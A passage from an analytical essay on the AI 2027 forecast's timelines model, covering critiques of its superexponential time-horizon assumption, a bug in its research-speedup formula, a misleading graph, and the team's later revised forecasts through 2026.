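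METR's data offer a partial test. If each doubling of task length is easier for AI than the last, difficulty should rise more slowly as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds no such slowing above 30 minutes. From there up to about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end, each doubling of length adds roughly the same difficulty. This counts against doublings getting faster in the range that AI has covered since early 2025. For longer tasks, difficulty could still rise either more slowly or more steeply. Lifland expects doublings to become substantially easier only when tasks take weeks to months, which is just beyond the range METR has measured.

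titotal's most concrete challenge concerned the far end of the curve. With the middle values, AI would go from a horizon of 1,000 working years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks. What could change so much in that time? The company would have nearly the same chips, data and staff as before, and new methods do not arrive on a schedule. AI speeding up research can't be the explanation, because the simulation counts that separately. And an AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish even one 1,000-year task, so it could not learn much from practising on them. titotal suspected that the intuition behind the curve was partly counting the research speedup twice.

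If length is defined relative to humans, AI 2027 can answer that an AI able to carry out a 1,000-year project may be almost as good at a 10,000-year one, and that a slight improvement in its judgement might close the gap. That seems fair, but the forecast depends on an earlier part of the curve, where AI gets from 1.5 working months to 10 working years in about 8 months. Exponential growth would take 28 months. It is much less obvious that someone who can handle a six-week project has most of what a ten-year one requires.

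### How much weight the curve deserved

Lifland later tried to put numbers on the intuition by comparing the difficulty of different jumps in task length, without knowing what the numbers would imply for the model. Lifland thought going from 1 to 4 weeks was about two-thirds as hard as going from 1 to 4 hours, which implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much progress as the last. Lifland also thought going from 1 to 4 years was only about one-seventh as hard as going from 1 to 4 weeks, which implied a factor of 0.7.

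By Lifland's estimates, AI 2027's constant factor of 0.9 therefore shortened the early doublings too quickly and the later ones too slowly, but these differences nearly cancel. Using 0.93 until the horizon is between a week and a month, and 0.7 from then on, puts the 10-working-year threshold at 35 to 39 months, compared with 37 in the original. This makes the choice of 10% look less arbitrary as a summary of Lifland's views, but it is not evidence that those views are right. Lifland too called the estimates weak evidence, while noting that there was little else to go on.

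The authors nevertheless concluded that 45% was too low a probability for superexponential growth. By 2026 Lifland put it at about 90%, but his range for its strength was wide and included factors as mild as 0.99. Over 16 doublings, a factor of 0.99 saves only about 7% of the time, so the 90% is a less dramatic claim than the original 45% on a factor of 0.9. In their first reply to titotal, the authors said that someone who rejects superexponential growth should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely if they accept the rest of the updated model.

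### What later measurements suggest

In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, about 4.75 doublings above the one-hour horizon of February 2025. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.5 months to about 2.7 by then. METR put it at 3.6 months, halfway between the two. The total time fits a constant doubling time better. At 4.5 months each, the doublings would have taken about 21 months, which matches the actual time, whereas they would have taken less than 18 if each had been 10% shorter than the last.

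This check is rough. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the starting horizon was uncertain. A fitted rate also averages over many months, so the latest doublings may have taken less than 3.6 months. The curve would also roughly fit the measurements if the first doubling had taken 5.3 months, which is well inside the forecasters' interval. A 10% shrink would then give 27 hours after 21 months and a current doubling time of about 3.2 months. The measurements therefore count against AI 2027's combination of a 4.5-month first doubling and a 10% shrink more than against shrinking doubling times in general.

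Calendar dates are also an imperfect test because AI 2027's claim is about effective compute, the computing power it would take to train an equally good model with the methods of a fixed reference year. AI 2027 predicts that each doubling will need a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. Even if that is right, doublings could take longer if companies can no longer expand their computing power so quickly. Doublings could also get shorter if AI helps with research, even if the prediction is wrong.

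According to Lifland, a more telling sign would be AI success rates falling less steeply as tasks get longer, which should happen if AI is getting better at long-horizon agency in particular. He told AXRP that this was "maybe not happening yet". The reanalysis of METR's data points the same way. Assuming the same steepness for every AI predicted results better than fitting each one separately, on all but one of 12 measures. The simpler model may have predicted better only because it is less sensitive to noise, but a strong flattening should still have shown up.

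In August 2026 the authors listed this dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. They wrote that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They were also unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace human programmers. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, partly because they expect its growth to stay closer to exponential.

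## What the corrections and later revisions did to the forecast

In every run of AI 2027's simulation, AI speeds up its own development, even if doubling times don't shrink for any other reason, so the growth that Lifland and Jurkovic called "exponential" also becomes faster than exponential. titotal thought the label was misleading, and the authors later added that it described growth before accounting for AI's help with research. The largest outright mistakes critics found were in this part of the forecast.

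### The error in the research speedup

The simulation measures the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate. With exponential growth and Lifland's middle values, the distance is about 73 months. AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The code averages this speedup with 1, because the other half of progress comes from computing power, which AI research does not change.

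What happens in between depends on a formula. In the published code, the speedup grew by the same factor over each equal step of progress:

v = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

where x is the share of the distance covered. Halfway, this gives the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06.

titotal exposed the fault with a backcast, which means running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. Each step back divides the speedup by the same factor, so it soon falls below 1. With Jurkovic's values it was around 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had been holding researchers back. Jurkovic himself thought they had helped slightly.

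Lifland had meant to apply the steady growth only to the gain from AI, which is the speedup minus one:

v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

Halfway, this gives a speedup of 1.87. Going backwards, the gain shrinks towards zero, so the speedup never falls below 1. In support of Lifland's account, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* notes that the original code stored the speedups with the 1 already subtracted, which would have been an odd choice for the formula it used. Lifland took responsibility for missing a fairly simple bug.

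The two formulas agree at the start and the end but differ in between, where the simulation spends most of its time. Lifland's 73 months of progress take 38.4 months of calendar time under the published formula and 47.7 under the intended one. This 9.3-month difference is close to the delay the authors found, with the fix moving their median 9 months later.

The forecasters also checked the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research, and it roughly matched. This is weak support, since the six were team members, a co-author of the forecast and scholars working with the team, and nobody had measured the true values. The fix also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse. The forecasters attributed the good fit largely to luck, because they hadn't run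 a backcast before publishing. They wrote that they would have found the bug if they had.

### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a curve of rising time horizons that ran through points for past models and reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal found that no run of the simulation had produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models in METR's data. The authors told titotal that those models' horizons were too short to mean anything, but they had kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. Including the missing models made the fit look worse.

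Lifland explained that the curve was a simplified stand-in for the scenario's path. The curve had no separate AI research speedup, so the larger percentage was a crude way to make up for that. He had planned to replace the curve with a real run but ran out of time before the launch. He later compared it with runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it lay at the edge of their range.

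The AI 2027 team then found that, because of a bug, the curve was not the one they had meant to draw. Their code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. They apologised and agreed that they should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly.

The faulty graph mattered because AI 2027's authors had used it to interpret new results. When OpenAI released new models in April 2025, Scott Alexander wrote that their time horizons had landed on AI 2027's faster curve. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the superexponential prediction but said it was far too early to tell. The authors argue that the mistake understated their case. The faulty curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run ending in March 2027, so the new models would have been above a correctly drawn curve instead of on it.

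That is right about the direction of the evidence. But a point above the line mostly shows that growth was fast at that moment, and the authors concede that it is better evidence about the doubling time than about whether each doubling takes less time than the last. One commenter on titotal's critique called the graph deceptive. The authors' account of a rushed launch is plausible, but readers had no way of knowing that the curve and the simulation were separate.

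### The other corrections

The first revision came before titotal's critique. The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for good criticism, and Peter Johnson was one of the two critics who received $500. He suggested or inspired a set of changes that Lifland made in May 2025. The team put them on its website without announcing them, for which Lifland apologised. Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement now lists how many months each change moved Lifland's median.

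| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 later | 8 later |
| Shrinking doublings may begin only at longer horizons | 5 later | 1 earlier |
| Uncertainty about how much of progress comes from software | 3 later | 2 later |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | 1 earlier | 3 earlier |
| New assumptions about growth in research staff | none | 4 later |
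| New assumptions about growth in computing power | none | 2 later |
| Uncertainty about how much each doubling shrinks | 1 later | 1 later |
| All changes together | 18 later | 15 later |

The rows don't add up to the totals because Lifland simulated each change separately, with random error of a month or two.

Diminishing returns made the largest difference. In the revised model, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. If all the research so far counts as one unit, the next step takes one more unit, the one after takes two, and the one after that takes four. AI that multiplies the effort still speeds up progress, but some of the extra work goes into problems that have become harder.

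The second change lowered to 25% the chance that doubling times shrink from the start, and added more chances for the shrinking to begin as the time horizon grows. titotal found this odd because the apparent speedup in METR's data could no longer support it. Lifland replied that the conceptual argument for shrinking doubling times was stronger for long tasks.

titotal also found that part of the "benchmarks and gaps" method had no effect. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores to date the method's starting point, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, far wider than the curve implied. The curve itself depended on a guess about the highest possible score, and when titotal let the data determine the ceiling, AI appeared to have nearly reached it already. The authors defended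 adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.

All the corrections, together with a few small improvements by the authors, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In their first reply to titotal, the authors had written that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later amended this to say it plausibly would.

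None of these 27 months came from changing the 4.5-month doubling time. About 22 came from two changes to how the forecast models AI speeding up research: the bug fix and diminishing returns. But changing the doubling time could have mattered just as much. Even with the corrected formula, a doubling time of 7 months would lengthen Lifland's exponential path by more than two years. The next model did adopt a longer doubling time in late 2025, but that was not one of these corrections.

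### The forecasts from December 2025 on

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It starts in 2012, so every run can be compared with the past, and it includes diminishing returns to research. It also forecasts a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland considers this somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so someone whose views hadn't changed should have given an earlier date for it, but the team's dates became later.

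| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The April 2025 row gives their overall views, which already put the milestone later than the time-horizon method did. Those views therefore moved less than the corrected model's forecast, but the change of milestone makes the delay look smaller than it was.

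A shorter assumed doubling time was a major reason for the reversal in spring 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters assumed faster growth because of METR's revised measurements and several strong new models. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time of four months.

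In August 2026 the team added two ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive that don't depend on time horizons. The one it trusts most extrapolates coding uplift. In the AI Futures Project's simple version, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) at 5 months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the milestone in spring 2028. The full model also allows for doublings to shorten near the end and for AI's help with research. One reader quoted its uplift-based median for Kokotajlo as October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

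The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, and the team's forecasts became slightly earlier than in April. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. His model gave 70%, but he lowered it because he thought that figure was too confident.

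The agreement between the three methods is less impressive than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company without programmers gains nothing from a tool that multiplies programmers' output. The reply was that AI will gradually take over more of the work until it can do all of it, which makes uplift a reasonable indicator. Another reader objected that revenue can keep rising because of adoption and financing terms even if AI itself doesn't improve.

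### How events compare with the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive around November 2027, and at 70%, in early 2028. So by August 2026, AI 2027 had been too fast, but by much less than the corrected time-horizon model implied.

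The authors graded their own predictions to get these percentages. They dropped some older predictions from the August comparison and included one about a survey of how important the public thinks AI is. That prediction was their worst miss, but it has little to do with how fast AI improves. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't appear to have happened.

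In November 2026 the forecast moved sharply again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the speedup 5 months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is more advanced than the Automated Coder, and is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

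The new forecast therefore relies heavily on the same source of speed that the original code had overstated. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for the same share throughout that range, its contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4, and the lower figure is no more than the team had assumed for May. Research speedup had also been far behind the scenario's other measures in August. Some of the change may be real, but research speedup is hard to estimate if it can go from well behind to 5 months ahead in one quarter.

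### Whether to publish such a model

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to people basing life decisions on this one, which titotal had seen happen. A physicist, titotal wrote, expects a model to have strong conceptual support or to pass tests against existing data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

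The AI 2027 team answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a large cost now for benefits that last a whole career. One applicant might estimate a 10% chance that AI as capable as people arrives before graduation and decide to go anyway. An applicant who dismisses the question as too speculative is in effect assuming that such AI is far off. Citing "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter either, since it could mean equal odds for each of the next thousand years or a real chance within five. The team prefers an explicit model with intuitive adjustments to intuition alone, and compares AI 2027 to war games, which armies hold without expecting them to predict a war.

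They also regard large corrections as normal in this field, and cite an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson that had influenced theirs. Fixing some of that model's key inputs would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This supports their claim that AI 2027 was no worse than its predecessors, but also titotal's view that nobody should rely heavily on the dates.

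Commenters on the critique disagreed about the model's purpose. One thought the authors had tuned the model's many adjustable inputs to match their intuitions, so the real evidence was that well-informed people had those intuitions. Another saw the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends, and thought nobody should have expected a simple extrapolation to produce the whole worldview.

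Publishing the code clearly helped, because it let outsiders find the errors and the authors build a better model. The way they presented the results is harder to defend. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning about the role of judgement because he feared outsiders would dismiss the work as useless, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The authors added such a disclaimer to the supplement in December 2025, after almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks.
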